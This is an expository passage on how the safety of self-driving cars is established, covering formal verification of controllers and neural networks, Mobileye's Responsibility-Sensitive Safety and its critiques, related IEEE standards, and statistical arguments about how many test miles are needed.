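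A second study concerned a safety controller that must prevent a collision with anything in front of the car. Selvaraj proved that the car never exceeds a certain speed at or beyond a certain position. He acknowledges that he assumed, rather than proved, that keeping to this limit avoids a collision. An advantage of the proof is that it would still hold if the ordinary planner were a neural network, because the model lets the planner request any acceleration within given bounds and the safety controller steps in when necessary.

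Selvaraj and his co-workers also found two ways of "proving" that a bad controller is safe. In one, the model lets obstacles react to the car, so a controller that never brakes counts as safe because the obstacles always move out of its way. In the other, the assumptions exclude every situation in which the car would need to brake. Both proofs are formally correct, so a proof checker would accept them. The group worked out conditions that exclude these two errors, but other modelling errors remain possible, so an outside assessor would have to study the model as well as check the proof.

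Engineers would find verification easier to adopt if it were fully automated. In *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018) set out to test how close the field was to full automation. They formalised rules for a finite number of cars on a straight road, based on Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), and posed five problems. The first is whether cars that follow the rules can ever collide, and another is whether every accident has at least one responsible party.

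None of the ten automatic tools examined (two were versions of the same program) could even express these problems. Some could not handle the non-linear equations of motion. Others accepted an exact acceleration but not a range, or needed a fixed limit on time or distance. None supported the kind of delays in the model or a precise notion of robustness to small measurement errors.

The result was about automation. Roohi and colleagues considered their definitions precise enough to enter into an interactive theorem prover, where a person guides the proof, and someone had already proved a simplified version of the system safe by hand. Writing the rules down also helped by showing that, under the original rules, a rear car that had come to a full stop in a dangerous situation could never move forward again. Roohi and colleagues thought this made no sense in practice.

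### Why nobody can specify a pedestrian in pixels

All of these proofs take the output of the perception software as given. They start from a list of objects with positions and speeds, to which an engineer can apply a distance formula. The perception software starts from camera images, and even a 640 by 480 pixel colour image consists of 921,600 numbers.

The obvious requirement is that the software reports a pedestrian whenever one is in the picture. A specification of this would have to state which combinations of those 921,600 numbers show a pedestrian. It would have to include people in wheelchairs, people half hidden behind vans and children in Halloween costumes, and exclude people on advertising posters. That specification would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, which no engineer can write.

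Researchers usually verify a narrow property called local robustness. They take one image that a person has labelled "pedestrian" and check whether a neural network gives the same answer for every image in which each pixel differs by no more than a small amount. The question is precise, and a computer can sometimes answer it. But the answer applies only to small changes to that one image. It guarantees nothing about a different pedestrian, and it relies on a person's label for the original image.

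Making the neighbourhood larger does not solve the problem. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) points out that a set large enough to include the same street at night also contains images that no camera could form. A network may fail on those images without being dangerous on the road.

### From 300 neurons to 100,000

Verification has become much easier computationally. Many neural networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Each unit is in one of two states, so 300 of them have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, an algorithm that handles a unit's two states separately only when necessary. They applied it to 45 networks of 300 ReLUs each, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones.

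Those networks were small, and their requirements were unusually easy to specify. Their inputs were distances, angles and speeds, so the researchers could write the requirements in plain geometry. For example, if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not indicate that there is no conflict. Requirements for a network that receives camera images can't be written this way.

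Later tools mostly rely on bound propagation, which pushes a range of inputs through the network layer by layer and encloses each unit's output between two straight lines. For example, if a unit's input *x* can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, its output lies between 0 and (*x* + 1)/2. The range computed for the network's output may be wider than the true one but never narrower, so a network that passes has the property. The tool can tighten the result by splitting the input range into pieces. Since 2020, developers have compared their programs in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. α,β-CROWN, a bound-propagation tool, won it every year from 2021 to 2024.

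Ghalan and colleagues applied a basic version of this method to driving in September 2026. They trained four networks, each with between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs, to turn a camera image directly into a steering command. Two were for a highway and two for an urban arterial road, both simulated. For each road, one network was trained only in clear weather and the other also in fog, at night and in low sun. The car drove at a constant 20 miles per hour and could drift 0.668 metres (2.19 feet) from the centre of its lane before part of it crossed the line.

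To describe bad weather mathematically, they rendered the same view twice, once in clear conditions and once in fog, for example, and blended the two:

*x*(*s*) = *x*<sub>clear</sub> + *s*(*x*<sub>fog</sub> − *x*<sub>clear</sub>), with *s* between 0 and 1

The verifier then had to handle one unknown number per view instead of thousands of unknown pixels. It calculated the most that fog of any strength could change the steering at each of many points along the road, and averaged the changes. Ghalan and colleagues derived a tolerance from the sideways drift that a constant steering error Δ*δ* causes over a time *T*, which is *v*²*T*²Δ*δ*/(2*L*) for a car with speed *v* and wheelbase *L*. The tolerance was about 0.84 degrees, and they certified a network for a condition if the average change stayed below it.

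| Road and training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear weather only | certified; stayed in lane | refused; left lane | refused; left lane |
| Highway, all conditions | certified; stayed in lane | certified; stayed in lane | certified; stayed in lane |
| Arterial, clear weather only | refused; left lane | refused; left lane | refused; left lane |
| Arterial, all conditions | refused; stayed in lane | refused; stayed in lane | certified; stayed in lane |

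The verdict matched the simulated drive in ten of twelve cases, and no certified network left its lane. All six highway verdicts matched, but Ghalan and colleagues had chosen *T* by observing when cars left their lane on that same road, which weakens that evidence. They did not readjust *T* for the arterial road, where four of six verdicts matched. The only network certified on the arterial road, for low sun, drifted as far as 2.19 feet, which used up the whole margin.

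The two mismatches arose because the verifier allowed the strength of the fog or darkness to vary from one point on the road to the next, in whatever pattern was worst for the steering. In a simulated drive, the strength is the same throughout. The calculation therefore covers far more conditions than any set of drives could, and takes only a few minutes on one graphics processor, but it can also fail a network because of weather that would never occur.

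Ghalan and colleagues' most interesting claim is that the arterial network trained only in clear weather failed between the test cases, where ordinary tests would have missed it. With fog at full strength, the network's average steering error was 0.69 times the tolerance, which would have passed, but in the worst case, at 41 per cent strength, it was 1.01 times the tolerance. With low sun, the error was 0.37 times the tolerance at full strength and 1.87 times at 60 per cent.

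Ghalan and colleagues' own drives only partly support this. The simulated car left its lane in full-strength fog and low sun, even though its average error was within tolerance in those conditions. Ordinary tests caught these failures. The bound on the steering is a theorem, but the step from that bound to safe driving is an engineering estimate that needs further tests. Ghalan and colleagues say they plan to test the car in the intermediate conditions next.

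### What more computing power would not fix

Some of the obstacles in these studies are computational. Burgio and colleagues note that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of interacting components, and people who can guide a proof by hand are scarce. But Loos and her colleagues made the highway proof manageable by splitting it into stages, and neural network verifiers now handle hundreds of times as many units as Reluplex did in its first application. Faster computers and better algorithms should help further.

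Other obstacles concern the specification. Nobody has written down what counts as a pedestrian in an image, and Selvaraj's study assumed without proof that keeping to a speed limit at a given position would prevent a collision. Burgio and colleagues describe a related difficulty in a driver-monitoring system built from a chain of learned components. Each component's accuracy has been measured, but they list as an open problem how to derive the accuracy of the whole system from those figures. Until someone solves it, there is no agreed figure on which to base a proof about the planner.

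The environment model is a third problem, and Ghalan and colleagues consider it the main one for networks that drive from camera images. They first tried a standard physical formula for fog, which reproduced the simulator's foggy images fairly well. They abandoned it because the network reacted far more strongly to it than to the rendered fog. They also left out rain, because the simulator's raindrops change at random from moment to moment and can't be modeled as a blend of two images. The verifier could have handled the calculations in both cases, but they lacked a suitable description of the weather.

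Models of other people raise the same problem. Very cautious models produce the false alarms that Seshia and colleagues had warned about. Selvaraj describes the opposite danger, theorems that are true only because nothing in the model challenges the car. The right limits depend on how hard drivers brake, how often they run red lights and how suddenly pedestrians step off the kerb, and engineers can learn that only by observing traffic.

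## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: a formal rule offered to regulators

In 2017 Mobileye proposed that regulators choose limits of this kind, such as the hardest braking by the vehicle ahead that a car must allow for. A common mathematical rule would then determine how the car must drive. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) called the rule Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* and offered it to the whole industry, whatever planning software a company used. They feared a "winter of autonomous driving", in which interest would collapse because nobody could guarantee safety or build the cars cheaply enough to sell millions. They argued that test miles could not supply the guarantee and that the existing standards for car electronics did not deal with traffic, where many drivers react to each other.

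### From no crashes to no blame

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that no car can be guaranteed never to crash. In their example, a car on a motorway has others ahead, behind and on both sides. If the car on its left swerves into it, no manoeuvre will prevent a crash. Any busy road with more than two lanes produces this situation, so a car that uses such roads can't avoid it. But people would not blame the driver in the middle. Because one party is usually at fault in a crash, the researchers promised instead that the car would never cause one.

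Responsibility-Sensitive Safety started from four rules that human drivers already know: keep your distance from the car in front, leave room for the cars beside you, treat right of way as something others give you, and take care where you cannot see. Mobileye now lists a fifth rule, to avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. "Cause" does not have its legal meaning here. If another driver runs a red light and the automated car has time to stop, it must stop, and it shares the blame if it does not.

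Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set two requirements for a definition of blame. An automated car should be blameless under the definition only if it is also blameless by common sense, and a car that avoids all blame should still be able to keep up with normal traffic. Each requirement is trivial to meet alone, the first by always blaming the automated car and the second by never blaming it.

### The safe following distance

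For two cars in one lane, RSS starts from the same worst case as the highway proof by Loos, Platzer and Nistor six years earlier: the front car brakes hard while the rear car is still accelerating. The gap has to make up the difference between the two stopping distances:

*d* = *v*<sub>r</sub>*ρ* + *aρ*²/2 + (*v*<sub>r</sub> + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *v*<sub>f</sub>²/(2*B*)

Here *v*<sub>r</sub> and *v*<sub>f</sub> are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *ρ* is the rear car's response time and *a* is its maximum acceleration. As in the highway proof, *b* is the braking the rear car can be sure of and *B* is the hardest the front car may brake. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. Multiplying out the brackets gives the same condition as in the highway proof.

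The formula compares only where the cars stop. That is enough if *B* is greater than *b*, because once the speeds are equal, the front car slows faster and the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, works through the possible cases and calls the assumption that *B* is greater than *b* crucial.

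Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and the front car brakes at up to 8 metres per second squared. It can then stop in 25 metres. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond and may accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared during that time, so it could travel 10.25 metres and reach 21 metres per second before it brakes. The distance it then needs to stop depends on the minimum braking it is sure to apply.

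| Rear car's assured braking (m/s²) | Rear car's stopping distance | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47.0 m | 22.0 m |
| 4 | 65.4 m | 40.4 m |
| 3, as on a slippery road | 83.8 m | 58.8 m |

The middle row almost matches the two-second rule that learner drivers are taught, which gives 40 metres at this speed.

The highway proof required every car to obey the control rule. Mobileye needed a guarantee that would still apply among human drivers who do not obey it, so its researchers had to define blame.

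### Blame time and proper response

RSS also defines a safe sideways distance, which must leave a small margin between two cars even if both drift towards each other during the response time and then correct. A situation is dangerous only when the sideways distance and the distance along the road are both unsafe. Under this rule, two cars side by side in their own lanes are not in danger, and neither are two cars far apart in the same lane.

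The blame time is the last safe moment before a dangerous situation begins. Each driver must then make a proper response, which depends on which distance was still safe at that moment. If the distance along the road was still safe, the rear car has *ρ* seconds to react and must then brake at *b* or harder, while the front car must not brake harder than *B*. If the sideways distance was still safe, one car has drifted or cut in, and both must stop moving towards each other. A driver who fails to make the proper response between the blame time and a crash is responsible for the crash, and two drivers can share responsibility.

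By the main theorem, a car that always follows these rules is never to blame for a collision. The proof is by induction, one moment at a time. The car begins at a standstill or in a situation that is not dangerous. If the situation is still not dangerous at the next moment, there is no collision. Otherwise, the car has been making its proper response since the blame time. If a collision happens, the other party must have broken the rules, because two proper responses together make a collision impossible. The same step applies to each later moment, for a journey of any length.

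This means the rule takes little computation to apply, because the car's computer can check each neighbour separately and does not have to search through possible futures. The rule's demands cannot conflict, since each one is a form of braking, along the road or across it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues left hidden road users and places without lanes, such as car parks, out of this proof, and described extending it to them as tedious but straightforward. They pointed out that if all road users followed the rules there would be no crashes, because every crash has at least one party to blame.

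### The child behind the parked car

How slowly a car must drive past places where pedestrians may be hidden depends heavily on how blame is defined. Suppose a child runs out from between parked cars into a residential street at 10 km/h. With the values in the 2017 paper, the child's safe distance is about 15 metres, which is wider than most such streets. The situation is therefore dangerous as soon as the child appears, perhaps only 0.3 metres ahead of the car. To be sure of stopping, the car would have to travel at less than 1 metre per second, even if it kept 5 metres away from the parked vehicles.

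Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues thought this too defensive, because nobody drives at the speed it required, so they wrote a separate definition for the case. The car is not responsible if it brakes properly once the child is visible and if its average speed from then until the collision is lower than the child's. With a response time of half a second and braking at 4 metres per second squared, their formula lets a car 5 metres from the parked row drive at about 4.6 metres per second (17 km/h). That is a careful speed, but it did not follow from the original theorem, and they reached it by changing what counted as the car's fault.

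The Register's *Mobileye's autonomous cars are heading to California* (2018) called the approach dangerously myopic because the car's owner would decide what "cause" means. That is unfair in one respect, since Mobileye published its definitions and asked regulators to help set them, whereas a company that relies on an unpublished planner makes the same choices privately. The objection does apply to how people hear the promise that a car "never causes a crash." It sounds like a fact about the car, but under RSS a car can keep that promise and still hit a pedestrian who steps out against a red light when the car is too close to stop.

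### Who picks the numbers

The proof holds for any values of *ρ*, *a*, *b* and *B* as long as *B* is greater than *b*, so the safety of a real car depends on who picks the values and how well. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulation to set them at "reasonable values", with different ones for wet roads, ice or snow. They described some of the values, including *B*, as limits of reasonable behaviour, not necessarily physical ones.

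The theorem still holds if the driver in front brakes harder than the rules allow, because that driver is then to blame for the crash. Suppose the rear car follows at 40.4 metres, as in the middle row of the table, and the car in front, which has good tyres, brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8. In the worst case, the rear car hits it at about 23 km/h. But the theorem does not apply if the rear car cannot brake as hard as its computer assumes, because it then cannot carry out its own proper response. Suppose it follows at 22 metres because its computer assumes braking of 6 metres per second squared, but the road allows only 3. It can then hit the car ahead at about 53 km/h.

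More cautious values make the car safer but require more space on the road. Hasuo quotes a published example with a response time of 0.3 seconds, which would shorten the 40.4 metres to 34.1. He says the values depend on traffic law, regional customs and the vehicle. According to a Mobileye fact sheet, the variables can be tuned for a country, a situation or an operational domain so that societies and regulators accept the result. Two cities could therefore adopt the same theorem but accept quite different levels of risk.

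Data on human driving does not settle which parameter values RSS should use. *VLM-CASE* (2026), a paper on adapting safety margins to the surroundings, cites several attempts to calibrate RSS from recorded traffic. Values that match the average driver can be too lax in bad conditions and too cautious in good ones.

### Ice, slopes and unknown brakes

The most detailed early critique of RSS came from a project funded by Intel, Mobileye's owner. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) set out to check and improve RSS. Jack Weast worked for Intel, and Philip Koopman and Beth Osyk worked for Edge Case Research, a safety company in Pittsburgh. These ties gave them a reason to favor RSS, so the problems they report deserve more weight than their overall support for it.

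Koopman and colleagues confirmed the distance formula for common situations but found a gap in it. Suppose both cars again travel at 20 metres per second, but the rear car brakes at 8 metres per second squared and the front car at only 4. The formula gives a safe distance of zero, because the rear car would stop well short of the front car's stopping point. Yet the rear car closes in by nearly 1.9 metres before its better brakes take effect, so cars travelling bumper to bumper would collide before they stopped. The original proof had excluded this case by assuming that the front car brakes harder. But the same paper remarked that a robotic car can brake better than a typical human driver, so the assumption is likely to fail when a robotic car follows a human-driven one. Koopman and colleagues added a term to the formula to cover this case.

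The physical assumptions behind Responsibility-Sensitive Safety were harder to get right than the algebra. A car's braking depends on the grip between tyre and road, on the slope, and on whether the car is turning, since grip used for steering is not available for stopping. The car ahead may have better tyres or brakes than is standard for its model. Using average road conditions does not solve the problem, because in snow the front car may brake on a cleared track while the follower, slightly to one side, is on ice. Sensors also make errors, and there is always some chance that a run of bad readings will cause a crash.

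Koopman and colleagues calculated safe distances between two cars travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) under different assumptions about brakes and grip. The results ranged from 1.4 metres to 727 metres. A car that always assumed the worst conditions would leave more than half a kilometre on a dry summer road, and other drivers would not tolerate it. They also describe a situation in which no distance is enough, where the front car slides down one side of an icy valley, part of the way up the other, and then back down into the car behind.

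One proposal was to divide the operational design domain (ODD) into many small parts, called micro-ODDs. One might cover flat, dry, divided highways at 54 to 56 miles per hour, and another might cover steep roads with patches of ice. Engineers would prove the car safe within each part, using the worst-case values for that part only. The car would then estimate which part it was in and switch between them, perhaps slowing down before a bridge in near-freezing weather. A company could start with a vehicle that stays below 20 km/h in most conditions and add faster modes as it validated them.

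"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" acknowledges that the rule does not remove the uncertainty. The remaining uncertainty is about whether the car has correctly recognised its surroundings. This is an improvement, because engineers can measure how often the car gets this wrong, but the accuracy of the measured frequency depends on how much driving they have observed.

### Extensions and a rival

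RSS needs a separate rule, with its own proof, for each kind of situation. Hasuo, a computer scientist at Japan's National Institute of Informatics, and his colleagues developed a logic for writing these proofs formally instead of on paper. Its basic statement is that if condition *P* holds at the start, running the control program *α* will end with *Q* true and keep *S* true throughout. For a following car, *P* is that the car is at a safe distance, *α* is the proper response, and *S* is that no collision occurs.

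The original rules barely use *Q*, because they only prevent crashes. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes an extension, Goal-Aware RSS, which also guarantees that the car reaches its goal. The test case was a car that has to stop at a given place on the hard shoulder. If it only brakes whenever another vehicle comes too close, it may never get there. The method splits the task into stages, such as changing to the next lane, and works backwards from the final stop to find what must be true before each stage begins. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) applies the same logic to intersections. Splitting the task makes long manoeuvres manageable, but somebody still has to list the situations the car will meet.

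Braking in response to every danger also has a practical drawback. *The Safety Shell* (2023) proposes a competing design with several driving channels and compares it with an RSS layer in simulated faults. In both tests where an object stayed in front of the car, the RSS layer could not keep the car going. Its interventions required braking at 8 metres per second squared, which is close to an emergency stop.

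The chip company Nvidia published a rival model, the Safety Force Field, in 2019. It gives every road user a safety procedure, usually braking, and calculates the region each would pass through while carrying it out. When two of these regions are about to overlap, both road users must start their procedures. This avoids separate rules for distances along and across a lane. Mobileye publicly accused Nvidia of copying RSS. The two models share their main weakness, because both guarantees hold only if other people stay within assumed limits and the car locates them correctly.

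### What standards bodies adopted

Mobileye and Intel took RSS to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an engineering association that writes technical standards. Weast chaired the working group for more than two years. When he stepped down, Francesca Favaro of Waymo became acting chair, according to IEEE (2022). The group published its standard, IEEE 2846, in April 2022.

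For a set of traffic situations, the standard lists the kinds of assumption about other road users that any safety model must consider, for example that the car ahead may brake at up to some maximum rate. It does not set that maximum or require Mobileye's formula. According to the scope statement on the IEEE working group's web page (*WG*), the standard does not cover errors of perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the whole system.

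A companion document, IEEE 3321, followed in 2024. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* describes it as offering ways to find values for a given type of road and situation. Seven years after Mobileye asked regulators to set the numbers, engineers had agreed on which numbers a company needs and on ways to look for them. An assessor can use this agreement to ask a company what it assumed about the car in front and why, but not to decide whether the answer is good enough.

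The China ITS Industry Alliance went further towards adopting RSS itself. According to Mobileye, the alliance approved a standard, 0116-2019, that takes its definitions of minimum safe distance, dangerous situation and proper response from RSS. But an industry alliance does not license cars, so meeting the standard does not by itself give a carmaker permission to put its cars on the road.

### Sensing errors and the redundancy argument

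Like the earlier proofs, RSS takes the output of the perception software as given. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020) uses RSS within a larger design and notes that RSS assumes perfect detection of all road users and no malfunctions.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues knew this and dealt with sensing separately. They wanted dangerous sensing mistakes to occur no more than once in a billion hours, and testing for that directly would take over a billion hours of recorded driving. They proposed three sensing systems based on different technologies, with a majority vote on whether a situation is dangerous. The vote goes wrong only if at least two systems make the same mistake at once. Suppose each system misses a danger with probability *p* and reports a false one with probability *p*. The chance that the vote goes wrong in either way is then at most

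6*cp*²

where *c* measures how far the systems tend to fail together, and equals 1 if their failures are independent. With *c* at 1, each system may fail about once in 80,000 hours and the vote will still meet the target. Recordings in the order of 100,000 hours would then be enough to check each system, they argued, instead of a billion.

The saving in test hours depends on *c*, the factor by which joint failures exceed what independence would predict. "On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" supports a low value by comparing how sensors fail. Radar works in bad weather but can be misled by metal objects, while cameras struggle in bad weather but are not misled by metal. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but it tends to make cameras miss objects and lidar detect objects that are not there. This comparison makes a low *c* plausible but does not measure it. If the systems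 fail together a thousand times more often than independence would predict, the combined error rate is also a thousand times higher. Measuring *c* directly requires observing joint failures, and if the argument is right, these are far too rare to appear in 100,000 hours. The evidence for independence therefore still lacks the billion hours of data that redundancy was meant to make unnecessary.

Mobileye still builds on this division. It now describes two perception subsystems, one using only cameras and the other using radar and lidar, and multiplies together the probabilities that each will miss a critical object. It measures perception by the mean time between failures. For driving decisions, it uses RSS, sets a target of no failures, and leaves regulators in each territory to decide how to balance safety and usefulness.

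Mobileye's safety target for the whole car has changed considerably since 2017. That year, its researchers called attempts to guarantee safety from accumulated mileage "naive at best" and wanted a fatality rate a thousand times lower than that of human drivers. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) calls for an overall failure rate at least as good as the human one. As a second condition, the car must pose no unreasonable risk, and its provider must be open about which risks it considers unreasonable. Mobileye will soon have to meet both conditions as an operator, since it plans to launch its own robotaxi service in an American city in 2027, as Popa reports in *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027* (2026). RSS can help the company explain which risks it considers unreasonable, but it will need driving data to show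 the failure rate.

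## Road miles and the statistics of rare crashes

The simplest way to measure a car's failure rate is to drive it and count the failures. A regulator could make this a deployment gate by requiring a car to cover a set number of miles before the public may use it. But deaths are rare compared with the distance people drive. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013, and 32,719 people died on the roads. That is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or one every 92 million miles.

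### The rule of three

Suppose a car has the same small chance *p* of killing someone in every mile, whatever happened in the miles before. Its chance of covering *n* miles without a death is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is almost exactly e<sup>−*pn*</sup>. By the usual convention, a clean record rules out any value of *p* that would produce such a record less than 5 per cent of the time. The borderline value satisfies

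e<sup>−*pn*</sup> = 0.05, or *pn* = ln 20 ≈ 3

After *n* miles without a death, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n* deaths per mile. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the same reasoning to calculate how far driverless cars would have to go to show that they match the human fatality rate. That rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 divided by the rate) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Google's 55 test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by then.

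A short test shows far less. In California, a light vehicle must log 50,000 miles before moving to the next phase of testing, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. If the car has no crash of any kind in that distance, its crash rate is probably below one per 17,000 miles. Human drivers have a reported crash about once every 526,000 miles, so the car could still be crashing 30 times as often as they do. The test provides almost no information about deaths, because a car a hundred times as deadly as the average human driver would get through 50,000 miles without killing anyone about 95 per cent of the time.

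### Showing that a car is better than a human driver

The figure of 275 million miles is a best case because it assumes that nobody dies. One death raises it to about 435 million. Many cars at least as safe as a human driver would also fail the test. A car exactly as safe would average three deaths in 275 million miles, so it would pass only one time in twenty. A car twice as safe would pass less than a quarter of the time.

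Measuring a fatality rate, as opposed to putting a ceiling on it, takes much longer. The margin of error on an estimate from *x* deaths is about 1.96/√*x*, so an estimate accurate to 20 per cent needs 96 deaths. At the human rate, those take 8.8 billion miles to accumulate. To show that a car is better than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock used

*n* = *λ* × ((1.645 + 0.842)/(*h* − *λ*))²

where *h* is the human rate and *λ* the car's. The number 1.645 sets the confidence at 95 per cent, and 0.842 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement that is really there. Because the difference between the rates is squared, halving the improvement roughly quadruples the miles. A car with 20 per cent fewer deaths needs 11 billion miles, and one with 5 per cent fewer needs 215 billion, which would take the same 100 cars nearly 10,000 years.

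| What the miles must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no events | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20 per cent better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

These figures are based on a fixed, known human death rate, but the rate changes over time, so the benchmark would change during a test that lasts for decades. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues report in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) that the rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and had risen to 1.20 by 2024. At the 2024 rate, the rule of three gives 250 million miles instead of 275 million.

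### A billion hours, and again after every change

Mobileye's 2017 argument against relying on mileage was harsher because it set a stricter safety target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put human driving at one death per million hours and wanted a thousandfold improvement, to one per billion, a figure they based partly on aviation standards. They estimated that demonstrating this rate would take on the order of a billion hours of driving, or thirty billion miles. By the rule of three, 95 per cent confidence would require about three billion hours without a death.

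They also proved that a long test can easily miss a dangerous car. Suppose a car kills someone on average once every 100 million hours, ten times as often as the target allows. After 100 million hours of testing, there is still about a 37 per cent chance that nobody has died, in which case the record looks the same as a perfect car's.

A developer who completed the test would have to start again after the next update. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that changing a single line of code creates a new system from the tester's point of view. Old recordings do not help with planning software, because other drivers react to what the car does, and a different planner would have led to different traffic. They did not think a simulator solved the problem either. It might predict one planner's accident rate perfectly and still be wrong about its replacement, if the new planner occasionally makes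 an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers, because nobody would have modelled how people react to it.

Treating every edited line as a new system is too strict when an assessor can inspect the software. Correcting a spelling mistake in a log file, for example, does not change how the car drives. The rule is much more reasonable for a retrained neural network, because nobody can tell how its behavior has changed by comparing the old and new weights.

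Researchers studying software for aircraft and other critical systems had reached both conclusions in 1993. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing. Observing one failure would take over a million years with a single test unit, and 114 years with 10,000.

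Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also asked whether engineers could extrapolate from how a program improves as they fix its bugs. In one experiment, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to less than 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 fixes. But the later bugs cause failures so rarely that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

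Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if an observer starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is one half. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours therefore require a billion failure-free hours of testing. They added that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse it can make the program, so confidence after a fix has to come from running the program again. They did not expect proof to provide the missing confidence either, because the model behind a proof may not match reality.

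### Counting commoner crashes and simulating rare ones

In April 2016 Peter Bishop, a safety engineer at the British firm Adelard, proposed a test that would need fewer miles than RAND had estimated. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, posted to a specialist mailing list, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, because seat belts and airbags stop most crashes from becoming fatal and autonomous cars will still have them. A hundred cars driving 10,000 miles each would then be enough to show a crash rate no worse than that of human drivers. Martyn Thomas (2016) added that the cars must meet the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers they are compared with.

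Bishop's proposal, the strongest of the replies to RAND, makes the numbers manageable, but Thomas's condition is hard to meet. Scanlon and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, cite a study of an automated fleet in San Francisco. During early testing, the cars drove in areas where the crash rate was below the county average. After the commercial launch they moved into denser districts, and the estimated human crash rate for the same driving rose to more than 30 per cent above the average. The same cars would look much better or worse depending on the benchmark. People also leave many crashes unreported, perhaps 60 per cent by one estimate that Kalra and Paddock cite, while a test car's sensors record every scrape.

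A low crash rate is also weak evidence of a low death rate unless automated cars have the same mix of minor and serious crashes as human drivers. The United States had about 174 reported crashes for every road death in 2013. A driverless car might avoid most minor collisions in car parks but still fail to detect a pedestrian at night. If driverless cars crashed half as often as human drivers but each crash was three times as likely to kill, their death rate would be 50% higher.

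Another reply is to make rare crashes more common in simulation. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) trained models of human drivers on recordings of highway traffic and filled a simulated motorway with them. Their program then learned which combinations of traffic and driver behaviour tend to cause dangerous events, and sampled those more often. When estimating the true accident rate, it corrected for how much it had oversampled each combination. The method found dangerous events 2 to 20 times as often as ordinary random sampling, and it can run on many processors at once.

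The accuracy of the estimate depends on the model of ordinary traffic. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their data doesn't show how people behave around automated cars, and Mobileye's researchers expected simulators to get this behavior wrong. The method greatly reduces computing time, but someone still has to check the traffic model on real roads.

### Starting from a prior belief

All of these calculations assume the assessor knows nothing about the car before the test. In Bayesian inference, the assessor instead states a degree of belief beforehand, called the prior, and updates it with the results. This is risky when there are few or no failures, because a convenient prior can determine the answer. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, therefore developed a form of conservative Bayesian inference for cars. The assessor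 states only the beliefs they can defend, and the method uses the least favourable prior consistent with those beliefs.

In their main example the developers aim for a fatality rate *ε* that is a hundredth of the human rate *p*. An assessor is 90 per cent confident, before any road test, that they have succeeded. In the worst case, the remaining 10 per cent belongs to a car that is only just more dangerous than a human driver, since that car is the hardest to catch. The odds in favour of the good car are 9 to 1, and 95 per cent confidence requires 19 to 1. Driving *n* miles without a death multiplies the odds by about e<sup>(*p* − *ε*)*n*</sup>, so

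*n* = ln(19/9)/(*p* − *ε*) ≈ 69 million miles

This is a quarter of RAND's figure. If the assessor starts with only 10 per cent confidence, the odds have to rise from 1:9 to 19:1, which takes 476 million miles.

The reduction in miles comes almost entirely from the prior. Those 69 million miles raise the assessor's confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human from 90 per cent to 95 per cent, so the assessor must already be 90 per cent confident before the car goes on the road. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest that this prior confidence could come from verifying a simple safety subsystem, such as a runtime monitor, so a proof could reduce the miles needed.

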